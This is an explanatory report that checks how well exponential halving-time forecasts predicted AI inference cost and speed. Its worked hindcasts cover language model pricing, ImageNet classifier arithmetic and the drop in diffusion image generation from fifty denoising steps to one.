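# How well exponential extrapolation has predicted the cost and speed of running AI models

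## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Inference means running a trained AI model to get an output, such as a label for a photograph, a page of text or a few seconds of video. Training mostly happens once, but inference happens every time someone uses the model, so its cost and speed largely determine who can use the model and for what. Both have improved quickly for more than a decade. Forecasters often measure how long a cost took to halve and assume the next halving will take just as long.

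Many of these trends are now old enough to check. The tests below cover seven: the amount of arithmetic needed to classify a picture, the number of steps needed to generate one, the price of a language model of a given ability, the cost of a finished task, the price of renting chips, the speed at which language models write, and the cost and speed of generating video. Disputes over whether a forecast came true are often about which quantity the forecaster meant, so this section first defines the quantities and explains how forecasts are scored.

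### What happens when a model runs

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) divides a request into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt. The chip can work on all of the prompt's tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed is the limit. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the billions of numbers set in training) from memory again, along with a growing cache that represents the text so far. Decode therefore tends to reach the limit of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, long before the limit of arithmetic speed.

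For a model that fits on one chip, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, reduces decode to a single line:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, C the operations the chip performs per second, and b the batch size, or the number of users' requests the chip handles together. The left-hand term is the time spent reading, and the right-hand term is the time spent calculating.

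Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each and runs on a chip that reads 3 trillion bytes and performs a quadrillion operations a second (round figures, close to those of Nvidia's H100). Reading the weights takes 5.3 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one user takes 0.016 milliseconds, so a chip with one user spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. But one pass through the weights serves everyone in the batch, so the operator can add about 330 users before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and in this formula none of them waits longer than the first user did. At Erdil's assumed rent of $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $3 with one user and just under one cent with 330.

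Real services fall well short of that. The formula leaves out the cache and any traffic between chips, and it assumes 330 simultaneous users. It does show why the cost of running one model on one chip isn't a fixed number.

Most image and video generators start from noise and remove it over a series of denoising steps. Each step is a full pass through the network, so the number of steps affects their cost much as the number of tokens affects a language model's.

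### Price, cost, bill, latency and throughput

Price per token is what a provider charges its customers, usually in dollars per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. Most trend lines use it because providers publish it. The price is also a commercial decision. OpenAI doubles its input price and raises its output price by 50% for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rates at any length. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the two and cautioned that prices need not reflect the underlying cost.

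That underlying cost, the cost to serve, is what the provider spends to produce the output. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) computes it by dividing the hourly rent of the chips by the tokens they produce in an hour, and measures how it changes with the request rate. Two H100 chips, rented together for $13.96 an hour, ran the open model Mixtral 8x7B. At one request per second they produced roughly 250 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost $15.25. At 25 requests per second they produced around 4,500 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost $0.87. That is a 17.5-fold drop, a little over four halvings, with no change in the model or the hardware. The paper used synthetic requests and a cloud company's list prices, so the dollar figures will not carry over to a large AI company. Such a company's cost per token will still fall as its chips are used more fully, but it can get that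 gain only once.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far prices exceed costs. Erdil compared his model with market prices in 2024 and concluded that companies serving Meta's open Llama 3 models charged less than twice their chip rent. There is less evidence about companies that sell their own models. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026, down from 2.08 times in the second. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. The expense includes much besides answering customers, so the ratio doesn't measure the margin on inference. Still, its fall by a sixth in three months is a reason to doubt that price and cost move together.

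A customer's total bill is the price per token times the number of tokens, which has been rising. Suppose the price falls from $10 to $2 per million tokens while the typical answer grows from 500 tokens to 5,000, because the newer model first writes reasoning tokens, which are text for its own use that the customer also pays for. The cost of an answer then doubles, from half a cent to one cent. Crespo, in *Is the “cost of inference” going up or down?*, compares this to televisions. A set of any given quality gets cheaper every year, but households spend as much as ever because they buy better sets or more of them. That doesn't mean televisions have become more expensive, and Crespo thinks people who say AI has become more expensive switch from price to spending partway through their argument.

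Latency is the time a user waits for an output. Gaikwad separates the wait for the first token from the wait for the complete answer. Both depend on the length of the prompt, the queue and the network as well as on the model. Reasoning adds another wait, since the first token may be part of the reasoning rather than the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore also times the first token of the answer. According to the same document, the company began to include the initial wait in its calculation of output speed on November 3, 2026. If a 500-token answer starts after 2 seconds and finishes 10 seconds later, this change lowers its measured speed from 50 tokens a second to about 42. A single trend line fitted across that date will therefore include an apparent slowdown caused by the new definition.

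Throughput is how much output a machine produces per second across all its users. It can rise while serial speed, the rate at which each user's answer grows, falls. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* compares this to a house painter with eight apartments. If she finishes each one before starting the next, every apartment takes three hours and the whole job takes 24. If she moves on while each coat dries, she finishes all eight in about 14 hours, but the first tenant waits three or four times as long. Providers face the same trade-off when they serve more users on a chip, and it begins sooner than the simple formula implies because every extra user adds another cache to read. A provider can thus lower its cost per token by making everyone wait longer, which is a different trend from costs falling because the technology improves.

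### The same ability, or the best model on sale

Each of these quantities has to be measured for a particular model. A fixed-ability trend includes only models that reach at least a given score on the same test. Epoch AI built several of these trends by choosing a milestone, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, and tracking the price of the cheapest models that matched or beat it. The price of matching that GPT-4 score fell 40-fold a year. For other milestones, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

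Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole test runs instead, multiplying the tokens each model used by their price, and found a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date, rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both findings can hold because matching last year's result gets much cheaper even as using the best current model gets more expensive. Even per token, the best models could still be expensive. The venture capital firm a16z pointed out in November 2024 that OpenAI's o1 went on sale at $60 per million output tokens, the same price as GPT-3 at its launch.

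A middle option is to follow a market tier. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices of economy models halved every 1.10 years and those of mid-tier models every 1.55 years. That is much slower than most fixed-ability trends, presumably because the models in a tier keep improving, so part of the progress goes into quality rather than lower prices. But for the lowest band of scores on PhD-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of fixed ability fell only 1.7-fold a year, about the pace of Du's tiers.

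### The halving formula

An exponential forecast of a falling cost has the form

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

where C0 is the cost today, t the time from today and h the halving time. On a chart with a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. Most studies publish a yearly factor F, the number of times cheaper something gets in a year. To convert it, count how many halvings make up F and divide the year by that count:

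h = 12 months ÷ log2(F)

A tenfold fall is 3.32 halvings, so a cost that falls tenfold a year halves every 3.6 months. A cost that falls fivefold a year halves every 5.2 months. A cost that halves every two months falls 64-fold a year, because it halves six times.

| Source | What falls | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | List price, mid-tier models | 1.6× | 18.6 months |
| Du | List price, economy models | 1.9× | 13.2 months |
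| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a test run at a fixed score, slow end | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, fast end | 10× | 3.6 months |
| Epoch AI | Price per token at GPT-4's science score | 40× | 2.3 months |
| Epoch AI | Price per token, fastest milestone | 900× | 1.2 months |

Small differences in h lead to large differences in the forecast. After three years, a cost that falls fivefold a year is down 125-fold, and one that falls tenfold a year is down 1,000-fold. The fitting method also matters, even when the data are the same. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small Microsoft model, Phi 4, beat its science score for $0.12. A line through those two points falls about 26-fold a year. Epoch AI fitted a line through all the record-setting prices in between and got 40-fold a year. Over three years, the two forecasts differ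 by a factor of more than three.

### Naive extrapolation and first-order forecasting

Naive extrapolation projects a measured halving time forward unchanged, whatever caused the fall. The Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt recommends a more careful method he calls first-order forecasting, which projects the historical rate but also considers reasons it might slow down or speed up. In his terms, a zeroth-order forecast assumes that things stay as they are. He used first-order forecasting in 2023 to forecast how fast language models would write by 2030.

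His course chapter *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* gives examples of exponential trends that had to slow. Tesla's revenue grew about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that pace it would exceed half of the US economy by 2035. In early 2020, Covid cases doubled roughly every 4.5 days, a rate that would have infected everyone on Earth in about four months. The computing power behind the largest AI experiments grew tenfold a year from 2012 to 2018; when Steinhardt revised the lecture a year after writing it, the latest record suggested growth closer to twofold. He nonetheless thinks that most people underestimate how long trends last.

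Inference prices may fall more slowly in future, for fairly concrete reasons. An operator can fill an idle chip only once, and competition can't hold a provider's margin below zero for long. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs about 3-fold a year, halving them every 7.6 months. A naive forecaster projects the full 5-fold to 10-fold annual decline. Someone who believes margins have little further to fall would project less. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own numbers, because the steepest declines it measured were also the most recent.

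### Scoring a forecast

The score is the error factor, the actual value divided by the forecast value. An error factor of 1 means the forecast was exact. For a falling cost, an error factor of 10 means the forecast was ten times too optimistic, and one below 1 means the cost fell further than forecast. For quantities that improve by rising, such as serial speed, an error factor below 1 means the forecast was too optimistic.

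In this invented example, a forecaster sees in January 2024 that the price of reaching some test score has dropped from $20 to $5 per million tokens in twelve months. That is two halvings, so the halving time h is 6 months. The forecaster extrapolates four more halvings over the 24 months to January 2026, which gives a price of $5 ÷ 16, or about $0.31. The actual price in January 2026 is $1.25, so the error factor is 1.25 ÷ 0.3125 = 4. The price halved every 12 months instead of the forecast 6.

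A forecast of no change, $5, would also have been wrong by a factor of four, scoring 0.25 because it was too pessimistic. So an error factor of 4 does not by itself make extrapolation worse than predicting no change.

The score also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. If hf is the forecast halving time and ha the actual one, then

error factor = 2^(t/hf − t/ha)

With the same mistake about h, the invented forecast would have scored 2 after one year and 16 after four. A large error factor can come from a bad estimate of the rate or from a modest error compounded over a long time, so the reader needs to know the horizon to tell which. How large an error to expect, given the statistics of past trends, is a separate question.

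Many of these trends have no published, dated forecast. A hindcast can be used instead. It is an extrapolation made now, using only data available at some earlier date, and then checked against what followed. AI Impacts' *Description vs simulated prediction* describes this as asking how often, and by how much, people would have been wrong if they had bet on the trend at the time. Someone making a hindcast already knows the outcome and can unintentionally pick the starting point that gives the neatest result. The best protection is to use a rate published at the time. Each of the seven cases lists the date of the forecast or trend, the quantity it concerned, the halving time it implied, the outcome and the error factor, and hindcasts are labelled.

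## Image classifiers: arithmetic per picture, 2012 to 2020

The oldest of the seven trends concerns programs that name the main object in a photograph. Researchers test them on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which a classifier's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its first five guesses. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet classified ImageNet pictures more accurately than any earlier system, which prompted wide interest in neural networks. Later networks matched its accuracy with far less arithmetic, and in 2020 two researchers at OpenAI calculated how quickly the amount of arithmetic had fallen.

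### What Hernandez and Brown measured

Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) mainly covers training. They counted the operations needed to train each later network to AlexNet's accuracy, 79.1% top-5. The count fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. They chose training because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what those systems cost to run. In the accompanying OpenAI blog post, *AI and efficiency*, they acknowledged that inference accounts for most of a successful product's cost.

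The arithmetic in an image classifier consists almost entirely of multiply-adds, operations that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. In 2017 ShuffleNet, a network designed for phones, reached AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times fewer operations per picture, a halving every 15 months over five years. ResNet-50, released in December 2015, was more accurate than AlexNet, at 92.9% top-5. EfficientNet-B0 matched it three and a half years later with a tenth of the operations, a halving every 13 months.

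For the second comparison, Hernandez and Brown list 3.86 billion multiply-adds for ResNet-50 and 0.39 billion for EfficientNet-B0. For the first, they list 770 million for AlexNet and 140 million for the standard ShuffleNet, which is only 5.5 times fewer, so the 18-fold figure presumably refers to a slimmer version. *ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) lists a half-width ShuffleNet with 38 million multiply-adds and a top-1 accuracy of 56.8%, about the same as AlexNet's.

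Each inference rate is calculated from only two networks. Hernandez and Brown thought training and inference might improve at somewhat similar rates, but warned that they had far fewer data points for inference. EfficientNet-B0, the network that needed the least training to reach AlexNet's accuracy, used nearly three times as much arithmetic per picture as the standard ShuffleNet.

They declined to make forecasts, writing that credible ones were "a substantial enterprise" that they preferred to leave alone. But they did say that improvements of about twofold every five years would persuade them that progress had slowed.

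### How the networks saved arithmetic

These classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each layer produces a stack of maps called channels, and each channel records where some pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, appears. In an ordinary convolution, every output channel looks at a small square window in every input channel. The cost of a layer is therefore

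multiply-adds = h × w × k² × c1 × c2

where h × w is the size of the map, k the width of the filter, and c1 and c2 the numbers of input and output channels.

Shrinking the filter width k reduces the arithmetic. AlexNet's first layer used filters 11 pixels wide, with 121 weights for each pair of input and output channels, while later networks relied mostly on filters 3 pixels wide, with 9 weights. Two 3-pixel filters applied one after the other cover a 5-pixel window with 18 weights instead of the 25 in a single 5-pixel filter.

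Splitting the convolution by channel saves more arithmetic. MobileNet, a family of networks for phones, first runs one filter over each channel separately, then mixes the channels with filters one pixel wide. This reduces the multiply-adds per position from k² × c1 × c2 to k² × c1 + c1 × c2. With 3-pixel filters and 256 channels in and out, that is 67,840 instead of 589,824, or 8.7 times fewer. The mixing step accounts for nearly all of the remaining arithmetic. ShuffleNet reduces it by dividing the channels into groups, mixing only within each group, and shuffling the channels between layers so that information can pass between groups. With g groups, mixing takes g times fewer multiply-adds.

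MobileNet improved quickly for a while. According to the survey *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026), the first version reached 70.6% top-1 accuracy with 569 million operations per image in 2017. The large model of the third version reached 75.2% in 2019 with 219 million, 2.6 times fewer.

### The trend carried forward

The two tests here are hindcasts from the halving times that Hernandez and Brown published in May 2020.

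For AlexNet's accuracy, the extrapolation starts from the 2017 ShuffleNet result of about 43 million multiply-adds per picture, one-eighteenth of AlexNet's 770 million. *MicroNet* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the later result for comparison, a network designed to use extremely few multiply-adds that reached 80.1% top-5 accuracy with 11 million.

The other hindcast uses a higher accuracy, 79.1% top-1, which matches AlexNet's top-5 figure only by coincidence. EfficientNet-B1 reached it in May 2019. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, put that network at 1.40 billion operations, counting each multiply-add as two, which is 700 million multiply-adds. Five years later Liu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *GhostNetV3*, reached the same accuracy with 269 million multiply-adds. The hindcast extrapolates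 with the 13-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for ResNet-50's accuracy, the nearest they measured.

| Hindcast | Start | Halving time used | Forecast | Outcome | Error factor | Actual halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy (79.1% top-5) | 43 million, July 2017 | 15 months | 4.4 million, August 2021 | 11 million | 2.5 | 25 months |
| 79.1% top-1 | 700 million, May 2019 | 13 months | 30 million, April 2024 | 269 million | 8.9 | 43 months |

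At AlexNet's accuracy, extrapolation was too optimistic but still did better than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by a factor of nearly four. At the higher accuracy, extrapolation did much worse than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by a factor of only 2.6. That 2.6-fold gain took five years, while MobileNet's similar gain before 2020 took two. A 2.6-fold gain in five years is not far above the twofold gain that Hernandez and Brown had said would indicate a slowdown over the same period.

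The AlexNet trend was also approaching a lower limit. If arithmetic had kept halving every 15 months from 2012, a network of AlexNet's accuracy would need about 250,000 multiply-adds in December 2026. A standard input picture, 224 pixels square in three colours, contains about 150,000 numbers, so the network would have fewer than two multiply-adds for each. Li and colleagues point out that even a thin first layer needs 2.7 million multiply-adds. They also found that splitting by channel eventually stops helping. In networks of about 10.5 million multiply-adds, using four times their preferred number of groups lowered top-1 accuracy from 51.7% to 47.6%.

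Both error factors may be somewhat high, because someone may have published a network that reaches the same accuracy with less arithmetic. The source of the gains also changed. Liu and colleagues credit much of their result to better training, including distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) points out that new networks usually arrive with their own training recipes, so comparing the published versions doesn't isolate the effect of the design. The rate of improvement measured while designers were learning to split convolutions is therefore a poor guide to how fast training recipes will improve.

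ImageNet rates are nonetheless still in use. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed to train a classifier to a fixed accuracy halves about every 9 months, and argued that an accuracy target as low as AlexNet's understates progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes their figure among its estimates of algorithmic progress. The figure is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, which over five years implies a saving of anywhere from more than 100,000-fold to 5-fold. For inference, the arithmetic needed per picture fell slightly faster for the higher accuracy target than for AlexNet's before 2020, but more slowly in the two hindcasts.

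### Why fewer operations did not mean equally fast answers

Everything so far counts arithmetic, but a user waits for milliseconds. Ma and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Megvii, measured the difference on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card (GPU) and a Snapdragon 810 phone chip. They ran their own design, ShuffleNet V2, at four sizes:

| Multiply-adds per picture | GPU, batches of 8 pictures per second | Phone chip, pictures per second |
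|---|---|---|
| 591 million | 217 | 6.7 |
| 299 million | 255 | 11.8 |
| 146 million | 341 | 24.4 |
| 41 million | 417 | 57.0 |

The smallest network does one-fourteenth as much arithmetic as the largest. It ran 8.5 times faster on the phone chip but only 1.9 times faster on the GPU, so 3.8 halvings of arithmetic produced only 0.9 halvings of GPU time. If the same relation had held along the whole trend from AlexNet, halving the arithmetic every 15 months would have halved latency only about every five years on the GPU and about every 19 months on the phone. This conversion is rough because it rests on one family of networks at one date, but it shows how much the speedup depends on the chip.

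Memory is a large part of the explanation, as it is for language models when they write. For a mixing layer with one-pixel filters, Ma and colleagues count the memory accesses as

h × w × (c1 + c2) + c1 × c2 ÷ g

The first term is the memory traffic from reading the input maps and writing the output maps, and the second is the traffic from reading the weights. Splitting into g groups reduces the arithmetic and the weights but doesn't change the size of the maps. Designers then usually use the saved arithmetic to add channels, which makes the maps bigger. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on speed by holding the arithmetic fixed and raising the number of groups from one to eight, which let the channels grow from 128 to 360. By their formula, the memory traffic rises 2.8-fold. The GPU slowed from 2,451 batches a second to 634. In a smaller version of the test, the phone chip slowed by about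 30%.

Poor use of the chip also slows a network down. A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, so it works best on a few large operations, and each small one adds a delay to launch and synchronise it. When Ma and colleagues replaced one convolution with four smaller ones in a row, keeping the total arithmetic the same, the GPU ran at less than a third of its former speed, while the phone chip barely slowed. The usual count also leaves out simple steps such as adding two feature maps together, and removing some of these made both chips around 20% faster. Complete networks differed as much as these test pieces did. MobileNet's first version ran three times as fast on the GPU as a heavily grouped network called IGCV2, although both use between 560 and 570 million multiply-adds.

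The gap also shrinks the gain in the AlexNet hindcast. Li and colleagues compared their MicroNet models with MobileNetV3, whose designers had searched directly for low latency. At 21 million multiply-adds each, MicroNet was 4.5 percentage points more accurate, but at equal latency on an Intel processor its lead was slight. Operation counts may have fallen more slowly partly because designers turned to latency, as Ma and colleagues had urged. *ReGLA* (2026), which describes a family of small classifiers, reports times measured on an iPhone 16 Pro alongside operation counts.

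### The best classifiers grew while fixed accuracy got cheaper

Most of the record-setting networks used more arithmetic per picture than their predecessors. Desislavov and colleagues found that the most accurate classifiers went from 1.42 billion operations per picture for AlexNet in 2012 to 1,040 billion in 2021, counting each multiply-add as two operations, while top-1 accuracy rose from 56% to 90.2%. This 730-fold increase in arithmetic amounts to a doubling about every 11 months. Over a similar period, the accuracy of networks with roughly AlexNet's arithmetic improved from 56.5% to 79.1%, or 81.5% with extra training data. Desislavov and colleagues observed that a record holder usually needed a great deal of arithmetic, but that within a couple of years a network needing much less came close to its accuracy. Industry tended to adopt the later network.

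They then estimated energy by dividing each network's operations by the number of operations a chip of its time could do per joule. Better chips slowed the growth, but energy per picture still rose exponentially for each year's most accurate network, while across all the networks it stayed almost level. They saw no sign that efficiency would soon stop improving, and concluded that classifiers in general use could keep getting better at nearly constant energy.

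Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024), in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, measured the power drawn by 1,200 ImageNet classifiers on two Nvidia data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100. Desislavov and colleagues had estimated energy use by assuming that a chip always works at its peak speed. That method underestimated energy use by a factor of about three on average and nearly 40 in the worst cases. Because the error varies so much between networks, it can distort the slope of the trend.

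Yang and colleagues sorted the classifiers by year and found steady gains among the accurate ones that used the most energy, and less regular gains among those that used the least. Progress was "more stagnant" in between, where a user would look for high accuracy at low energy use. Each tenfold increase in energy also raised accuracy by less than the one before. The first took classifiers from about 40% to 80%, the second added 7 points, and the third added 3.

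Operation counts don't capture some savings. Yang and colleagues moved the same classifiers from PyTorch, a standard neural-network library, to TensorRT, Nvidia's software for optimising trained networks. Energy per picture fell about fourfold on average, or two halvings, with no change to the networks or the chips.

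## Image generators: from fifty steps to one

Image generators became much faster in 2022 and 2023, and the head of the company behind the most popular open one publicly predicted how much faster they would get. Most of the speedup after his prediction came from running the network fewer times per picture. Each picture needs at least one run, so this trend had a limit, and anyone could have estimated in advance when it would be reached.

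### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion, which the London company Stability AI released in August 2022, is a diffusion model. In training, the network receives pictures with random noise mixed in and learns to estimate the clean originals. Making a new picture starts from noise alone:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers.
2. The program fills a grid with random noise. In Stable Diffusion the grid stands for a compressed version of the picture, which saves a lot of arithmetic.
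3. The network takes in the noisy grid and the prompt and estimates the clean picture.
4. The program mixes that estimate with a little less noise than before and feeds the result back to the network.
5. After the last round, a decoder expands the compressed picture into pixels.

Steps 3 and 4 together make one denoising step. In the sampler that Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, describe, the mixing works like this:

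next grid = α × (estimated clean picture) + σ × (estimated noise)

The estimated noise is what remains of the current grid after removing the estimated picture. With each step, α grows and σ shrinks until no noise remains.

The model's first estimates are poor because pure noise is consistent with almost any picture that fits the prompt, so the best single guess is a blurry average of them all. Each step narrows the possibilities, which is why early users ran 50 of them. The steps for one picture must run in order because each needs the result of the one before.

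Most generators also use guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. Fifty steps therefore take 100 passes through the network.

The time for one picture is therefore roughly

latency = F + N × s

where N is the number of steps, s the time per step, and F the fixed work of reading the prompt and decoding the result. At 50 steps F hardly matters.

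### What Mostaque forecast

On 1 December 2022 Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive at the time, posted that the company and Nvidia had cut the time for 50 steps from 5.6 seconds to 0.9. He also announced a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 2 that would be at least 20 times faster and make good pictures in one to four steps. He expected it to cut the time for a picture on a MacBook Air from 8 seconds to less than one. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion could soon generate images much faster* reprinted the posts.

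He went further on the podcast No Priors in February 2023. He said that generating an image had taken 5.6 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip on the day of release, and that with the breakthroughs on the way "it will be 25 images a second". He called that a speedup of over 100 times (it is 140) and expected something similar for language models, but gave no date.

The time to generate an image fell from 5.6 to 0.9 seconds in about 100 days, which is 2.6 halvings, or one every 38 days. Nobody proposed extrapolating that rate, but it makes a useful hindcast because the results are absurd. An image would have taken 1.3 milliseconds by late November 2023 and three trillionths of a second by December 2026. The speedup came from running the same 50 steps more efficiently, and that kind of tuning runs out.

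Mostaque's forecast was more careful because he named the cause of the next speedup. Dividing 0.9 seconds by his 20-fold speedup gives 0.045 seconds, or 22 pictures a second, which is probably where the figure of 25 came from. But this assumes that every part of the 0.9 seconds shrinks in proportion to the number of steps.

Generating an image in one step achieves nearly all the speedup possible from reducing the number of steps. Going from 50 steps to one halves the number of model passes 5.6 times, and dropping the second pass for guidance adds one more halving. At one halving every 38 days, those reductions would have lasted a little over eight months. Any later gain has to come from making the remaining pass faster or reducing the fixed work.

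In Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, an interview from November 2022, he also thought image models would reach "a steady state in two years", meaning a standard model that everyone builds on. He expected video to take three to four years. He also expected models to shrink to a few hundred megabytes on a phone, partly because a million outside users find tricks that an internal team misses. His example was DreamBooth, a method for teaching Stable Diffusion a particular face, whose memory requirement fell from 48 gigabytes to 8 in three weeks.

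### How distillation removes steps, and what it cost in quality

The method behind the December announcement was progressive distillation, which Meng and colleagues extended to models that use guidance. They train a student network to imitate a slower teacher in two stages. In the first, the student learns to produce in one pass what the teacher produces in two, one with the prompt and one without. In the second, the student learns to cover in one step the distance that the teacher covers in two, then becomes the teacher for a new student, and the process repeats. Each round halves the number of steps, so the decline is exponential by construction, and it ends after a handful of rounds.

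Meng and colleagues measured quality with FID, which scores how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones (lower is better). On pictures 64 pixels square, with light guidance, their teacher scored 2.4 after 1,024 steps. The distilled model scored 2.2 with four steps and 14.9 with one. Their headline speedup of 256 times compares eight passes with the teacher's 2,048. Someone running Stable Diffusion with 50 steps and guidance uses 100 passes, so going to four would give at most a 25-fold speedup, which fits Mostaque's figure much better.

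On full-sized pictures the method did less well. Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, a paper from Stability AI itself, compared it with their own approach, using versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Method | Steps | Seconds per picture | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampler, no distillation | 25 | 0.88 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary sampler, no distillation | 8 | 0.34 | 31.7 |
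| Progressive distillation | 4 | 0.21 | 26.4 |
| Progressive distillation | 1 | 0.09 | 37.2 |
| Adversarial diffusion distillation | 1 | 0.09 | 19.7 |

The technique Mostaque was promoting in December 2022 reached four steps, but with visibly worse pictures. Generating good pictures in one step took another year and a different technique.

Sauer and colleagues took a different approach and trained the student against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real photographs. The student turns a noisy photograph into a clean picture in one pass, and training penalizes it whenever the discriminator classifies the picture as generated. Blurry averages are easy to detect, so this penalty pushes the student towards sharp pictures. Training also adds a distillation penalty, which uses a frozen teacher. The program adds noise to the student's picture,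 the teacher cleans it up, and the penalty depends on the difference between the two versions.

The student's image quality came mostly from the critic. Trained on the distillation penalty alone, the student scored an FID of 315.6 (lower is better), which is useless. With the critic alone it scored 20.8, and with both it scored 20.6. The teacher mainly improved how well the pictures matched the prompt.

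Sauer and colleagues trusted human judges more than such scores. They applied the method to SDXL, a larger Stability AI model with 3.1 billion weights, to make SDXL Turbo. In blind comparisons, judges preferred SDXL's 50-step images to the distilled model's one-step images, but they usually preferred the distilled model's images when it took four steps. The judges saw all images at 512 pixels square, with larger ones shrunk to fit, so the comparisons didn't reward finer detail at higher resolutions. The distilled model also produced less varied pictures.

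Maginative's *Stability AI Unveils SDXL Turbo for Real-Time Text-to-Image Generation* lists the first release's limits as a fixed size of 512 by 512 pixels, no legible text, and faces that sometimes come out wrong. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024), which describes a competing method, attributes the size limit to the choice of critic, which made training at high resolution impractical. Stability AI's researchers soon raised that limit. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) moves the critic into the compressed grid, so that training no longer needs to decode every picture. The resulting model, SD3-Turbo, matched its teacher's quality in four steps on pictures of about a million pixels, but as of March 2024, generating a picture in one step still reduced quality.

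### Four steps at the 2022 pace

Fifty steps in 0.9 seconds is 18 milliseconds a step. At that pace four steps take 72 milliseconds and a single step takes 18.

Stability AI's *Introducing SDXL Turbo*, from November 2023, reports that the model generated a 512×512 image in 207 milliseconds on an A100, using one step. The pass through the network took 67 milliseconds, and encoding the prompt and decoding the image took the other 140.

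Four steps at 67 milliseconds each, plus 140 milliseconds of fixed work, would take about 408 milliseconds. The 2022 pace implied 72, an error factor of 5.7. The fixed work alone takes nearly twice as long as that forecast. For a single step the error factor is 11.5, because fixed work makes up a larger share of the total time when there are fewer steps.

The 140 milliseconds the program spends on each picture outside the denoising passes also limit how much further progress on denoising could have sped it up. Fifty passes would take about 3.5 seconds, so cutting them to one makes generation 17 times faster instead of 50. Even if the last pass took no time, the program could make only seven pictures a second, so better distillation alone could not have brought this pipeline to Mostaque's 25.

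The larger network explains part of the forecast error. The timings for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million weights, work out to about 40 milliseconds per distilled step, plus 50 milliseconds of work that doesn't depend on the number of steps. Four steps took 0.21 seconds, 2.9 times the forecast. With one step, the fixed work took up more than half the time.

### StreamDiffusion and the fixed work

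The fixed work wasn't really fixed, though. Kodaira, Xu and colleagues, in *StreamDiffusion*, left the number of steps alone and rebuilt everything around them. They tested on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, and compared their pipeline with a standard one from the software library Diffusers. The task was to redraw existing pictures, as in a live camera filter:

| Steps | StreamDiffusion, milliseconds per picture | Standard pipeline |
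|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 634 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 653 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 695 |
| 10 | 62.0 | 803 |

In the standard pipeline, each step adds about 19 milliseconds, almost exactly Mostaque's pace, to a fixed 616 milliseconds that doesn't depend on the number of steps. Going from ten steps to one therefore saves only a fifth of the time. In StreamDiffusion, the fixed time is about 5 milliseconds.

Kodaira and colleagues achieved this through many small improvements. They used a much smaller decoder, computed the prompt's numerical representation once in advance, prepared and finished pictures in parallel with the network, and compiled the model with Nvidia's TensorRT, which alone halved the one-step time. The standard pipeline was also easy to beat. It converted numbers from one format to another on every request, and StreamDiffusion was comfortably faster even with all its own optimisations switched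 off. The advertised 59.6-fold speedup therefore reflects the slow baseline as much as the new method.

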